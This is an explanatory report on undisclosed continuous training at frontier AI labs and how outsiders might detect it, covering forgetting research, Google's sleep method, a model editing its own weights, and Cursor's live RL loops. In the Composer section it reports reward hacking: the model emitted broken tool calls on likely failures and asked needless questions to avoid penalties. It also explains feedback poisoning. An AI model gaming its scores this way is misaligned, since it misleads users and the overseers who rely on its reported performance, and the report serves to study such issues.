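# Undisclosed continuous training at frontier AI laboratories, and how outsiders could detect it

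## What continuous training means, and what would count as undisclosed

Continuous training means that a company keeps changing an AI model after people have started using it. Frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most capable models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them), usually say they finish training a model and then sell access to that version until a successor arrives. Outsiders cannot check this claim directly, because the model stays on the company's computers and they can only send it text and receive text back. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a few confident remarks by Anthropic staff made people wonder what the company knew that other researchers did not.

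### Weights, training and serving

A language model consists mainly of weights, a large collection of numbers that determine what it outputs for a given text. Training starts with random weights and gradually adjusts them until the outputs become useful. Engineers save copies along the way, called checkpoints. To serve a model, the company loads one checkpoint onto the machines that answer customers' requests. Answering a request only reads the weights, so a served model can handle millions of conversations without any change to its weights, unless its owner arranges otherwise.

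Take a coding assistant that proposes the next edit while a programmer types. The programmer either accepts the suggestion or ignores it and types on. Cursor, a code editor, has such an assistant, called Tab. (Cursor now belongs to a frontier developer, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).) Cursor trains Tab on its users' reactions by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model's own attempts receive scores and training makes the better-scored behaviour more likely. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified scoring rule: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 when the assistant shows nothing. If a suggestion has probability *p* of acceptance, showing it earns on average

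0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

which is positive only when *p* exceeds 25%. Training on this rule pushes the assistant to stay silent unless its suggestion has a better than one-in-four chance. Cursor's real rule also takes account of the size of the suggestion and of jumps to other places in the code.

One scored attempt is a rollout. Most laboratories produce rollouts in simulation. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, describes the standard set-up for code: a thousand copies of the model each receive an identical software project with a feature missing, and all of them try to supply it. Tab's rollouts come from real users instead, and this creates a difficulty with timing. The calculation that tells Cursor how to adjust the weights is

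∇*J*(θ) = E[ ∇log π(*a* | *s*, θ) · *R*(*s*, *a*) ],

where θ stands for the weights, *s* for the state of the user's code, *a* for a suggestion, π for the probability that the model gives to that suggestion, *R* for the score, and *J* for the average score that Cursor wants to raise. In words, training should make each suggestion more or less probable according to the score it earned, averaged over many suggestions. The average E has to run over suggestions that the model with the present weights made. After one adjustment the weights are different, and yesterday's acceptances and rejections describe a model that no longer exists. Data from the current version is called on-policy data. For Tab, the only way to get more of it is to put the new checkpoint in front of users and watch again.

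A company that wants to learn from live users through on-policy training has a technical reason to replace its served model often. If it trains in simulation instead, it can produce on-policy data continuously without any customer using the new weights.

### Memory, context and weight change

Companies and journalists use "learning" for several mechanisms that operate after a model's release, most of which don't change its weights. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues) sorts these mechanisms by whether the system keeps what it has learned in the current session, in an external store, or in its weights.

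Stored notes are the most common source of confusion. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announces a new memory system for ChatGPT, describes a background process that lets ChatGPT "learn from many conversations". According to OpenAI, this process writes and revises a body of remembered information, which users can review in summary and correct. An OpenAI help article says relevant details from past conversations "may be added to new ones". The model reads them there like anything else in the chat. Anthropic (2026) likewise advertised agents with stored memory as "self-learning systems", while the blurb for its workshop *Agents that remember* (2026) warns developers that an agent loses everything it learned when a session closes unless they add such a memory. Search can cause the same confusion. A model can correctly report this morning's news by looking it up, without any change to its weights.

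Long context works within a single session. The context window is the text that a model can take into account at once. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could hold about 2 million tokens (word fragments), or some 25 novels by Transformer's estimate. A programmer who pastes in the team's style guide will get suggestions in that style for the rest of the session, but the next session starts without the guide.

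Other designs do change some weights during use. Google's Titans, a research architecture, runs a small memory module beside the main model. The module adjusts its own weights when it receives surprising input, while the main model stays fixed. If the system discards those adjustments after the task, no change lasts. Google's "sleep" framework, a research method that the company publicised in October 2026, makes temporary changes permanent. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* explains that the model holds new information in temporary components while it works, then stops taking input, transfers that information into longer-lasting weights, and clears the temporary components for reuse. The article's concern about unannounced updates applies only if Google puts the design into its products, and a research publication is not evidence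 that it has.

Only lasting changes to a model's weights count as continuous training. In the coding example, this means the assistant's suggestions have changed and stay changed in a new session with all stored notes deleted and search turned off. Companies have had good reason to prefer notes to retraining, since retraining on new material tends to damage what a model already knows.

OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* states that the company may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the user leaves a particular setting on, and that by default it does not train on content from business and education workspaces. A later model can therefore be trained on a user's conversations. This is equally true at a laboratory that trains one model a year, so collecting chats doesn't indicate how often the weights change.

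### Four possibilities

Under *periodic release*, the maker of the coding assistant trains it, freezes it, and serves it until an announced version replaces it. Jain wrote in 2025 that most providers work this way, with a named release every few months. In December 2025, the law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend wrote in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that no laboratory had yet released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use.

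Under *rolling release*, a developer keeps training a model while serving it, and replaces the served version with a new checkpoint every few hours, days or weeks. Cursor does this with Composer, its larger coding model. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours.

In *live updating*, use changes the served weights directly, for one user or for everybody, without a separate release. When a programmer rejects a suggestion, for example, the weights that produce the next one are already slightly different. The lack of a separate release matters for both safety and detection. Cursor tests each Composer candidate and deploys it only if the results are good, but under live updating there is no candidate to hold back or name.

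In *internal continuous training*, the company trains a model without a lasting stop and its staff use it, but the company does not serve it to customers. This can occur alongside any of the other three possibilities, because they concern what the public receives.

If a company retrains its assistant every week and always sells it under the same name, it is practicing rolling release. The unchanged name affects only how much customers know about the retraining. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new version releases from continual learning because they consider a release a one-off act by the provider, without continuous, autonomous adaptation to experience. That exclusion is sensible for a yearly release, but it fits poorly with a pipeline that turns user reactions into a new checkpoint several times a day. An account of what laboratories do without disclosing it has to count such a pipeline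 as continuous training.

A provider could also keep one small LoRA adapter for each customer. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone. Training an adapter once at a customer's request is ordinary fine-tuning. But if the provider keeps retraining it on which suggestions that customer's programmers accept and reject, the weights behind those suggestions change with use. This is live updating if the new weights go straight into service, and rolling release if each new adapter passes through a deployment step. The provider could truthfully say that its base model never changes, and a tester with a different account would find no change. Commercial services already come close to this. Inc. Russia reports that the startup Trajectory lets clients connect an openly available model to their work applications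 and automatically retrains it on the feedback. Jackson and colleagues say that Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for single organisations.

The hardest case to classify is a training run that never stops, from which the company freezes a copy every two months and sells it. Customers get periodic release, since each copy stays unchanged after release, while the company is doing internal continuous training. A laboratory that pauses for some weeks after each release and then starts training the successor from the old weights could fit either category, depending on how long a pause must be to count as a lasting stop.

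### Degrees of disclosure

A company is most open when it announces each change with a date. OpenAI's *Changelog*, its public record for developers, does this for chat-latest, listing a first release on 28 May 2026 and updates on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October. The name is an alias for a model currently used in ChatGPT, and OpenAI can point it to a different model over time. A snapshot is a checkpoint with a fixed name, so a customer can keep using one version. OpenAI's *chat-latest* documentation lists only chat-latest itself as a snapshot, so a developer who uses the alias can't go back to an earlier version. In March 2025, when practice was looser, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) called a predecessor, chatgpt-4o-latest, risky to build on because of its "tendency to change without warning", and noted that the changelog had no entry for its newest change. Even a dated entry doesn't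 show whether OpenAI pointed the alias to a new checkpoint from a continuous training run or to a separate model that it had finished weeks before.

A general admission that a model keeps changing is a weaker form of disclosure because it does not give the date of each change. Cursor's statement that Composer changes as often as every few hours does not by itself tell users whether it changed last night. OpenAI's standing notice that the model behind chat-latest "will be regularly updated" would have the same weakness without the dated entries that accompany it.

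Terms that allow a company to train on customers' chats are weaker still when the company doesn't explain when it does so or which model it trains on them. OpenAI's wording about improving its models is one example. Such a permission is poor evidence of continuous training, because a company that trains on chats only for periodic releases needs it too.

At the far end, a practice contradicts a company's promise. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* makes an unusually firm commitment that the company does not update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID, and that an updated version gets a new ID. Proof that the weights behind one of these IDs had changed would therefore show that Anthropic had broken its promise. The commitment does not cover the convenience aliases of some earlier models. It also concerns only the IDs that customers use, so Anthropic could train an internal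 model for years without breaching it.

In this report, continuous training counts as undisclosed if the company has denied it, has only reserved the right to do it, or has said nothing about it. A general admission without dates counts as partial disclosure.

A model's behaviour can also change while its weights stay fixed. Anthropic warns that changes to the machinery around a model, such as the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, can produce minor differences in behaviour. On 25 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fixed an image-encoding bug that had made two of its GPT-6 models worse at understanding pictures, and it advised customers to rerun their evaluations. If OpenAI had said nothing, customers would have seen better results under the same model name, and some might well have attributed them to secret training. A change in behaviour, whatever its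 cause, is a silent update if the provider does not publicly tie it to a named version and date.

### The traces each possibility could leave

Pacchiardi and colleagues write a system's answer as a random draw from a distribution p(· | *z*, *x*), where *x* is the input and *z* is the state of the system at that moment, including its weights and any stored notes. For a frozen system *z* keeps its starting value. Now let a laboratory serve a frozen model in state *z*₀ while a second model, in state *w*, trains day and night in the same building. A customer's answer depends on *z*₀ and *x*, and *w* appears nowhere in the expression. Someone who puts a million questions to the service in January and the same million in March draws both times from one distribution, whether *w* changed every hour or never existed. No test of the served outputs, however large, can detect internal continuous training,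 and a result of "no change" does nothing to rule it out. If the company later releases a copy of *w*, the outputs do change, but they change once, at the release, as they would with any new model. (An internal model that the company put to work inside the service, say as a filter on answers, would be an exception, and to that extent the company would be serving it.)

| | Served outputs | Release record | Power and hardware | Documents | Insiders |
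|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic release | Steady between versions, apart from changes in the surrounding machinery | Named versions with dates | Heavy training load, perhaps without gaps if work on the next model starts at once | Version pages and release notes | Staff know of separate runs with a beginning and an end |
| Rolling release | Repeated shifts under one name | Frequent entries, a moving alias, or gaps where entries should be | Training load alongside the service, hard to tell from work on the next model | Engineering posts, changelogs, data-use terms | Staff who build and deploy the checkpoints |
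| Live updating | Shifts that follow use, possibly in one account only | Possibly nothing, since there is no separate release | Extra computation close to the serving machines, hard to see from outside | Data-use terms and privacy notices | Staff who run the service |
| Internal continuous training | None | None from the run itself; frozen copies, if the company sells them, may give hints | Sustained training load, which a series of ordinary runs would also produce | Internal records, and reports to regulators where the law requires them | Staff who train or use the model |

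## Experiments on training large models without a break

Whether a frontier laboratory could train a model continuously depends largely on catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a model trains on something new. Researchers first observed it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and according to Transformer, it is just as hard to avoid in today's language models. Several methods reduce it, but most of the public evidence comes from models far smaller than those laboratories sell.

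### Why new training overwrites old knowledge

A model does not store each fact in weights of its own. The same weights take part in many facts and skills, so changing them for one purpose affects the others. Training on new material repeats a single step many times:

θ ← θ − η∇*L*₂(θ),

where θ again stands for the weights, *L*₂ for the error on the new material, ∇*L*₂ for the direction in which that error grows fastest, and η for the size of the step. If *L*₁ is the error on the old material, a small step changes it by about

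Δ*L*₁ ≈ −η ∇*L*₁(θ) · ∇*L*₂(θ).

The old skill improves along with the new one when the two gradients point in roughly the same direction, but the old error rises when they point in opposite directions. Training continues in either case because the first formula does not include *L*₁.

An invented model with two weights, *a* and *b*, illustrates the damage. After its first training both weights equal 1. The error on the old task is 10(*a* − 1)² + 0.1(*b* − 1)², so that task depends far more on *a* than on *b*. The error on the new task is (*a* + *b* − 4)², which is zero when the weights add up to 4. Both weights affect the new error equally, so training moves both to 2. The new error falls to zero, but the old error rises from 0 to 10.1. Leaving *a* at 1 and moving *b* to 3 would also have brought the new error to zero, while raising the old error to only 0.4, but the new error has no term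 that favours that solution.

A real model has billions of weights and more room for such harmless solutions, but that room is limited. *Nested Learning* (2025) treats forgetting as a consequence of compression, in which a network of limited capacity has to lose some old information to store new information.

### Remedies for forgetting

The most direct remedy is replay, which means training on old material alongside the new. This puts *L*₁ back into the calculation. Replay suits a laboratory well because the laboratory still has its earlier training data, but part of the computation in every update then goes to material the model has already learned.

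Google has used replay on a large scale to train a model for its own programmers. According to HeadTopics' *Google、自社LLMでAIコード作成比率75%超えの開発効率革命*, a Japanese news item about a Google research paper, the company trained the model on about a trillion tokens of internal material, including code reviews, documentation and records of how engineers fixed failed builds. It added this material shortly before the end of the main training and mixed in the original general data to prevent forgetting. In a blind comparison among 29,000 Google developers, the model needed 23.1% fewer exchanges per task than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the share of its code that survived unchanged for 14 days was 16.8% higher. These figures show that the model learned from the new material, but they don't measure how much general ability it lost. They also describe one large addition of data rather than a long series of updates.

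A second approach restricts how far important weights can move. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* names elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, as one of the best-known examples. It adds a penalty to the new error:

*L*(θ) = *L*₂(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ *F*ᵢ (θᵢ − θ̂ᵢ)².

Here θ̂ᵢ is the value of weight *i* after training on the old task, λ sets the overall strength of the penalty, and *F*ᵢ measures how much the old task depends on that weight. To estimate *F*ᵢ, the trainer takes the gradient of the log probability of the old task's answers with respect to the weight, squares it, and averages the result over many examples. The penalty acts like a spring pulling each weight toward its old value, and the spring is stiffer for weights that matter more to the old task.

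In the two-weight model, suitable importances are 20 for *a* and 0.2 for *b*. With λ = 1, training now ends near *a* = 1.02 and *b* = 2.80. The old error is about 0.33 instead of 10.1, and the new error is 0.03 instead of zero. The method gives up a little of the new skill to keep most of the old one. It also treats each weight separately, although in a real network the effect of one weight depends on many others. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in models with 3 and 8 billion parameters (another word for weights), the method did worse than the paper's own method at learning to sort texts into categories that arrived in stages.

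With LoRA, the trainer can put new knowledge into two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, beside a weight matrix *W*. The model then uses

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*.

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* is eight columns wide and *A* is eight rows high, together they contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Removing the addition restores the old model exactly. But while it is in place it affects every answer, and if the trainer keeps updating the same small matrices, later updates overwrite what the model learned from earlier ones. Behrouz and colleagues therefore list LoRA among the methods that often lead to forgetting when developers apply them repeatedly. Giving each batch of new knowledge its own new weights avoids this, but the model keeps growing.

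The remaining remedy is to train the model on text it produces itself. MIT EECS's *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge* describes SEAL, a method in which a model receives new information, writes its own study material about it, and updates its weights on that material. Behrouz and colleagues compared methods on questions about a passage the model could no longer see. The base model answered 31.9% correctly, fine-tuning without self-written material raised this to 33.4%, and SEAL raised it to 46.7%. Rewriting a fact in several ways evidently helps a model use it later. But it doesn't by itself protect what the model knew before, and SEAL's developers acknowledge that repeated rounds can cause forgetting.

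Self-distillation addresses that problem more directly. One copy of the model, the teacher, has helpful material in its context, such as a worked demonstration. Another copy, the student, answers without the material, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Because the student trains on its own answers, the corrections stay close to what it already does. Behrouz and colleagues cite work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which self-distillation caused less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning. They also cite Kim and colleagues, who found that self-distillation on mathematics could lower performance on unfamiliar problems by up to 40%, partly because the models stopped expressing uncertainty as they reasoned.

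### Nested Learning and Hope

Google Research has published the most developed line of work on combining these remedies. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) announced the first part on 7 November 2025. The approach lets different parts of a model change at different speeds. An ordinary language model has only two speeds. Its attention layers respond to every new token but keep nothing once the context ends, and its feed-forward layers hold long-term knowledge but never change after training.

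Google's experimental design, Hope, fills the gap with a chain of feed-forward blocks:

*y* = MLP*ₖ*( … MLP₂(MLP₁(*x*)) … ).

Each block collects corrections as text passes through and applies them only after a fixed number of steps. The first blocks update often and hold recent information, while the last update rarely and hold lasting knowledge. The Decoder's *Google's Nested Learning aims to stop LLMs from catastrophic forgetting* shows a version with four levels, with update intervals ranging from 16 to 16 million tokens.

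Google tested Hope on models of 340 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The largest, trained on 100 billion tokens, averaged about 58% on a set of language and reasoning benchmarks, against 57% for Google's earlier Titans design and 52% for a standard model of the same size. Those scores mainly show that Hope works as a language model, which is necessary for continuous training but far from sufficient. Gabe Goodhart, an engineer at IBM, judged that the results did not solve the problem of forgetting, though he thought spreading updates over several timescales could reduce it.

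Behrouz and colleagues acknowledged two weaknesses of Hope in the later paper. Hope stores new knowledge in the same amount of space as before, so it postpones forgetting but doesn't prevent it. When several blocks update at the same time, the model can also lose information from all of them at once.

### The sleep method

They addressed this with the offline sleep phase. They posted a first version of the paper in September 2025 and a fuller one in June 2026. Google Research's *The sleep framework* presented the method to a wider audience on 27 October 2026.

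While the model is awake, it takes in text and its fast blocks accumulate corrections. Sleep begins when one of these blocks is due for an update, because the update could erase what the block holds. The system first calculates the block's new weights without applying them. It then sets up a teacher, which is the current model, and a student, which is a copy with the new weights in the fast block and a small low-rank "expert" added to the next slower block. Training adjusts only this expert, until the student behaves like the teacher despite its changed fast block. Finally, the system applies the update, switches on the expert, and clears temporary experts from the fast block so that it can reuse their space.

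To train the expert, the system maximises the average of

(1 − α)*r* − α*D*

over answers that the student generates. *D* measures how far the student's word probabilities differ from the teacher's, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The reward *r* comes from a completion exercise: the student receives the start of a text that the teacher wrote and has to continue it. It earns part of the reward for matching the meaning and part for matching the wording. If its continuation is 20 tokens long and needs three edits to become the teacher's 20-token version, the wording score is 1 − 3/20 = 0.85, provided that three edits fall within the permitted limit. Behrouz and colleagues added this exercise because a student trained on *D* alone had the knowledge but made poor use of it.

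In the second stage of sleep, called dreaming, the model generates practice texts about the new material. At each layer the system also activates a randomly chosen expert, which mixes in unrelated knowledge. The system keeps the texts that would change the weights most, along with a few random ones, and fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each with LoRA. If a copy then does better on the task, the system rewards the text used to train it, and reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to generate similar texts.

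Search Engine Journal lists four settings in which Google reported results. The first, which tests forgetting most directly, was translation from Manchu and Kalamang, two languages that were absent from the models' training and that they learned one after the other. A model that used only its context lost most of what it had gained, and a model given ordinary fine-tuning lost at least one of the languages. With three stages of consolidation, Hope did almost as well as when it learned each language separately. The second setting was recall from very long texts, where the sleep model scored close to perfect at lengths of up to 10 million tokens.

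The other two settings were learning facts from documents and solving competition mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. SEAL is the MIT method, GRPO is a common form of reinforcement learning, and OPSD is a form of self-distillation. The mathematics results are for a model with 8 billion parameters.

| Test | Base model | Best other method | Sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
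| Facts from one passage | 31.9 | 46.7 (SEAL) | 48.9 |
| Facts from 200 passages | 31.9 | 43.2 (SEAL) | 46.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 73.8 | 76.6 (OPSD) | 79.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 68.1 | 68.1 (GRPO) | 69.0 |
| HMMT 2025 | 42.4 | 45.1 (OPSD) | 46.1 |

Dreaming accounts for most of the improvement on facts. Without it, the score for 200 passages falls from 46.2% to 36.2%. The new parameters contribute less in mathematics, where removing them lowers the AIME 2024 score from 79.2% to 78.2%. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so even the 2.6-point lead over OPSD is less than one problem, averaged over 16 attempts.

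None of this comes close to updating a model every day. The model learned the 200 passages in a single training run, and the translation test used only two languages. A model that ran a sleep cycle every night would also keep using up space for new experts. Behrouz and colleagues suggest building that space in from the start and leaving it switched off, which fixes the total in advance. Search Engine Journal notes that Google did not say how much compute a sleep cycle takes, that nobody outside the team had replicated the results, and that the facts came from documents, not from conversations with users.

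### A model that edits its own weights

All of these methods use gradients, so they need training machinery that a service doesn't need for answering questions. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) tried to do without gradients. They gave Qwen3.5, an openly available model with 27 billion parameters, access to its own weights, its marked answers to practice problems and a Python session in which gradients did not work. The model could write code to change the weights and could run the changed version up to 20 times to compare it with the original.

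The model's main fault was that it often failed to finish its answers. In one session, 80.5% of its answers hit the length limit, but 96% of those it completed were correct. The model compared its internal activity during finished and unfinished answers, found a direction in which they differed, and weakened that direction by 5% in two matrices of one layer. Accuracy on 490 new problems rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

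Fan and colleagues then added a check on reserved practice problems before the model decided whether to submit its edit. Of the first eight sessions under this rule, five ended without an edit. The best of the other three raised accuracy to 63.8% by adding 0.5 to one setting in every layer of a particular type. In one typical failure before that edit, the model repeated a single sentence 549 times. The edit corrected a bad behavior, and the experiment did not test whether such edits could store new facts in a model.

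Each of the eight sessions started from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the previous one. Fan and colleagues stress that accuracy only rose over the sessions, but the rise reflects three separate attempts that happened to come in ascending order, which would occur by chance one time in six. It is unknown whether a second edit on top of the first would help or harm. Smaller models in the same family failed altogether: the 2-billion-parameter model made no edit, the 4-billion model withdrew edits that had left it unable to solve anything, and the 9-billion model submitted one that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. The result comes from one team's paper on one family of models, dated 19 November 2026, and is preliminary until another group repeats it.

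If the method did work repeatedly, a company could use it to change its models without leaving any sign of a large training run. Each of the sessions behind the largest gains took a few hours on a single graphics processor and used only the kind of computation used to answer customers' requests.

### What live updating would cost a large service

A method that avoids forgetting would still have to fit the way providers serve models. To produce a token, a machine has to read the model's weights from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Providers therefore process many users' requests in one batch, so that they all share a single reading. This would not be possible if each user had separate weights. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up a terabyte, so a million personal copies would take up a million terabytes. A million personal LoRA additions, each 0.4%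 of the model's size, would take up about 4,000 terabytes. A large company could store that much, and serving software can combine different additions in one batch because the main part of the calculation is the same for all users.

Updating one shared model avoids the storage problem, but then each user's feedback changes the answers that everyone else receives. The provider has to copy the new weights to all its machines, or customers will reach different versions of the model. It also has to discard saved intermediate results, such as those for a long document that a user is still discussing, because they came from the old weights. A common training set-up needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight for the weights, gradients and related records, while answering requests needs only one or two.

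Safety testing takes time that live updating doesn't allow. To be 95% confident that a model gives dangerous help in fewer than one in a thousand attempts of a certain kind, a provider needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure, and the result applies only to the weights it tested. Automated tests of this size can run every few hours, as Cursor's do for its own purposes, but specialists who probe a model for weeks can't start again after every update. Testing only the subject of the update isn't enough either, because Kim and colleagues found losses on unfamiliar problems. On the commercial side, Goodhart said, "If it worked yesterday, it should work today."

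Users can also poison the training deliberately. Cursor's simplified scoring rule, for example, has a 25% acceptance threshold. If honest programmers accept an insecure piece of code 10% of the time, training discourages it. Attackers who always accept it can push acceptance over 25% by accounting for just over one sixth of the occasions on which it appears. That would take an enormous number of accounts for popular code, but only a handful for an obscure library that a few dozen people use. A provider can filter suspicious feedback, limit the influence of each account and delay updates for inspection, but each measure makes the updating less immediate. According to Search Engine Journal, removing a single fact from a model's weights without damaging the rest is still an unsolved problem. Going back to an earlier checkpoint removes the poison, but also removes everything useful that the model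 has learned since.

### Which forms are plausible at frontier scale

Internal continuous training faces the fewest of these obstacles. A laboratory can replay as much old data as it likes, return to an earlier checkpoint when an update fails, and keep hostile users away from the training signal. Its staff can tolerate a model whose behavior changes from day to day. In its trillion-token project, Google used replay to add a large body of new knowledge to a model, then gave the result to thousands of its own developers. The published experiments do not show how well a model performs after hundreds of such additions, but if performance declined, a laboratory could return to an older checkpoint or retrain from scratch without any customer noticing.

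Rolling release is also plausible, because the developer can test each checkpoint before customers receive it. Google's sleep method would probably take this form in a commercial service. The model stops taking input while it sleeps, so a second copy with frozen weights would have to answer customers until the updated one replaced it.

The experiments do not show that a shared frontier model can be updated live. The sleep results come from models with at most 8 billion parameters and a handful of updates. The 27-billion-parameter model that edited itself never built on an earlier edit. None of these models had to learn from millions of people, some of them hostile, while answering them. Live updating of small personal additions is more realistic, because a bad update would harm only one account and the provider could delete that update. A laboratory may have solved some of these problems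 without publishing the solutions, so the public experiments give only a lower bound on what is possible.

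## Companies that openly train on live use

Cursor has gone further than the published experiments. It trains two of its products on users' reactions and replaces the served models several times a day. All the figures come from Cursor and a business partner, who had a product to promote. But Cursor's engineers also describe failures in the training process in detail, which suggests that the process is real.

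### Tab learns when to stay silent

Cursor's Tab assistant, which suggests a programmer's next edit, runs whenever the programmer types a character or moves the cursor. Jain and two co-authors reported in 2025 that Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor logs whether the programmer accepts each suggestion, converts the responses into scores, uses them to adjust the model's weights, and releases the new checkpoint to collect the next batch of data. Each round took 1.5 to 2 hours. At 400 million requests a day, Tab would handle about 25 to 33 million in that time.

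Cursor could have made Tab more selective without retraining it. Parth Thakkar found in 2022 that GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, used a small separate filter to decide when to show suggestions. The filter computed a score from 11 features, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing when the score fell below 15%. A stricter filter and a retrained model look much alike to a user, since the assistant makes fewer suggestions in both cases.

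The retrained Tab made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with an acceptance rate 28% higher. Suppose the old model showed 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 300. On the same work, the new model would show 790 and users would accept about 303, so the number of useful suggestions would barely change while unwanted ones would fall from 700 to about 487. A programmer might notice fewer interruptions, but probably no new abilities.

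### Composer's five-hour loop

Composer takes on larger jobs: a programmer describes a task, and Composer reads files, runs commands and edits the code. The training cycle that Jackson and colleagues describe begins when software in the editor records how users respond to this work. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current checkpoint and converts them into scores. It keeps the full scoring rule secret. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, declined to discuss rewards in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*.

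Next, the training system adjusts all the model's weights. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its test suites, including CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions. If nothing important has got worse, Cursor deploys the checkpoint. The whole cycle takes about five hours.

Cursor measured the benefit with A/B tests, which give some users the old version and others the new one. Edits by Composer 1.5 stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response delays fell by 10.3%. An individual would struggle to notice the first two gains. If 80% of the old version's edits survived and the gain is relative, about 81.8% of the new version's edits would survive. A programmer would have to follow more than 7,000 edits from each version to have a good chance of telling them apart, and Cursor might replace the new version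 the same day. Cursor also ran these tests behind Auto, a setting that lets Cursor choose the model, so many participants may not have known that Composer was answering.

Copying a large model to many machines every few hours is manageable. Composer 2 builds on Kimi K2.5, an openly available model with about a trillion weights, and a full copy is about a terabyte. But the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says that one step of reinforcement learning changes the weights so little that the compressed difference is only a few gigabytes. The serving machines download the difference and rebuild the full model. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, the company that ran the model for Cursor during training, said the machines pause for perhaps 30 seconds to swap the weights. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that the live loop uses the same machinery. Rolling release is therefore practical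 for a model more than a hundred times the size of those in Google's sleep experiments.

Cassano still considers live training inefficient. In simulation, Cursor can have the model attempt one task 16 or 128 times and compare the results. If 14 of 16 attempts succeed, the task was easy and one more success means little. With a real user, the model gets only one attempt, so the trainer can't easily tell good work from an easy task. Processors also sit idle while Cursor waits for users' reactions to the current checkpoint. And the model has to be good before live training can start, because people won't use a bad one enough to provide feedback. Cursor therefore teaches Composer reasoning and tool use in simulation and uses live training to refine the result. Dzhulgakov called live training "the cherry on top". If other developers also use it mainly for refinement, a sudden leap in a model's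 ability is poor evidence that its developer trains on live use.

### Faults learned from live rewards

Composer issues tool calls, which are short structured commands that read a file or run something in the terminal. A call in the wrong format fails. Cursor at first discarded examples that contained these broken calls, and Jackson and colleagues found that Composer had begun to produce them on tasks it was likely to fail.

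Invented scores show why. Let a success earn 1 and a failure −1. On a task that Composer completes 30% of the time, a genuine attempt earns

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4

on average. A discarded example has no effect on training, which amounts to a score of 0. Training on these scores makes broken calls more likely on any task with less than an even chance of success. Cursor fixed the fault by counting broken calls as failures.

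The other fault encouraged Composer to ask a clarifying question wherever an edit was risky. Part of its score came from the edits it made, and a question contained no edit that could lose points. Some questions are useful because programmers often give vague instructions, but the scoring rule never penalised asking too many. Cursor saw the editing rate falling in its monitoring data and changed the rule. Otherwise, the rate would have dropped steeply. Tab's scoring rule deliberately favours silence over a risky suggestion, but the similar incentive in Composer was accidental.

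Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such cheating harder to sustain. A model that cheats in simulation gets a higher score, while real users want their work done and respond badly when it isn't. That argument holds only if the bad responses affect the score. They didn't for the broken calls, because Cursor was discarding the examples that would have annoyed people.

Jackson and colleagues give no dates for either fault, so a programmer who remembers a bad week with Composer can't match it to a checkpoint, even though Cursor has openly described training on live use.

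Simulated training produces odd habits too. During the main reinforcement learning run for Composer 2, which used simulated sessions, the model started leaving long reasoning in code comments and at times used only the terminal. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes rewards Cursor added in response to habits like these. If a checkpoint with one of these habits had reached customers, they would have seen a new quirk that did not come from training on users.

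### Cursor's new owner

Cursor's new owner, Elon Musk's SpaceX, also makes the Grok models through its AI arm. According to Axios, the company describes Grok 4.5, its first model after the purchase, as "trained alongside Cursor". That could mean that the two teams shared engineers, that Grok was trained on Cursor's data, or that it practiced inside the Cursor editor.

The purchase gives a frontier laboratory a working live-training loop, the people who built it, and a large supply of user reactions. It does not show that Grok learns from those reactions. SpaceXSI's *Release Notes* (the AI arm's documents now use that name) list Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026, Grok 4.6 on 12 August and Grok 4.7 on 21 September. Periodic release would produce separate, named models like these.

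The notes also list Grok 4.7 Fast, which customers can use only in Cursor and in Grok Build, SpaceXSI's own coding tool. SpaceXSI describes Grok 4.7 Fast as the same model as Grok 4.7 at a higher price. If the company applied Cursor's loop only to the Fast version, its weights would soon differ from the public model's and that description would become false.

### Grok 4.20 and the promise of weekly upgrades

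A few months earlier, when the AI arm was still called xAI, Musk had promised weekly improvements to Grok 4.20. The evidence for the promise is thin. BASENOR's *Grok 4.20 Is Live* (2026), a blog post from a seller of Tesla accessories, dates the public beta to 17 February 2026, Beta 2 to 3 March, and Musk's confirmation of continuing weekly upgrades to 18 March. BASENOR credits a "Rapid Learning Architecture", but readers can't tell from the name alone whether any weights change or whether the model learns from its users.

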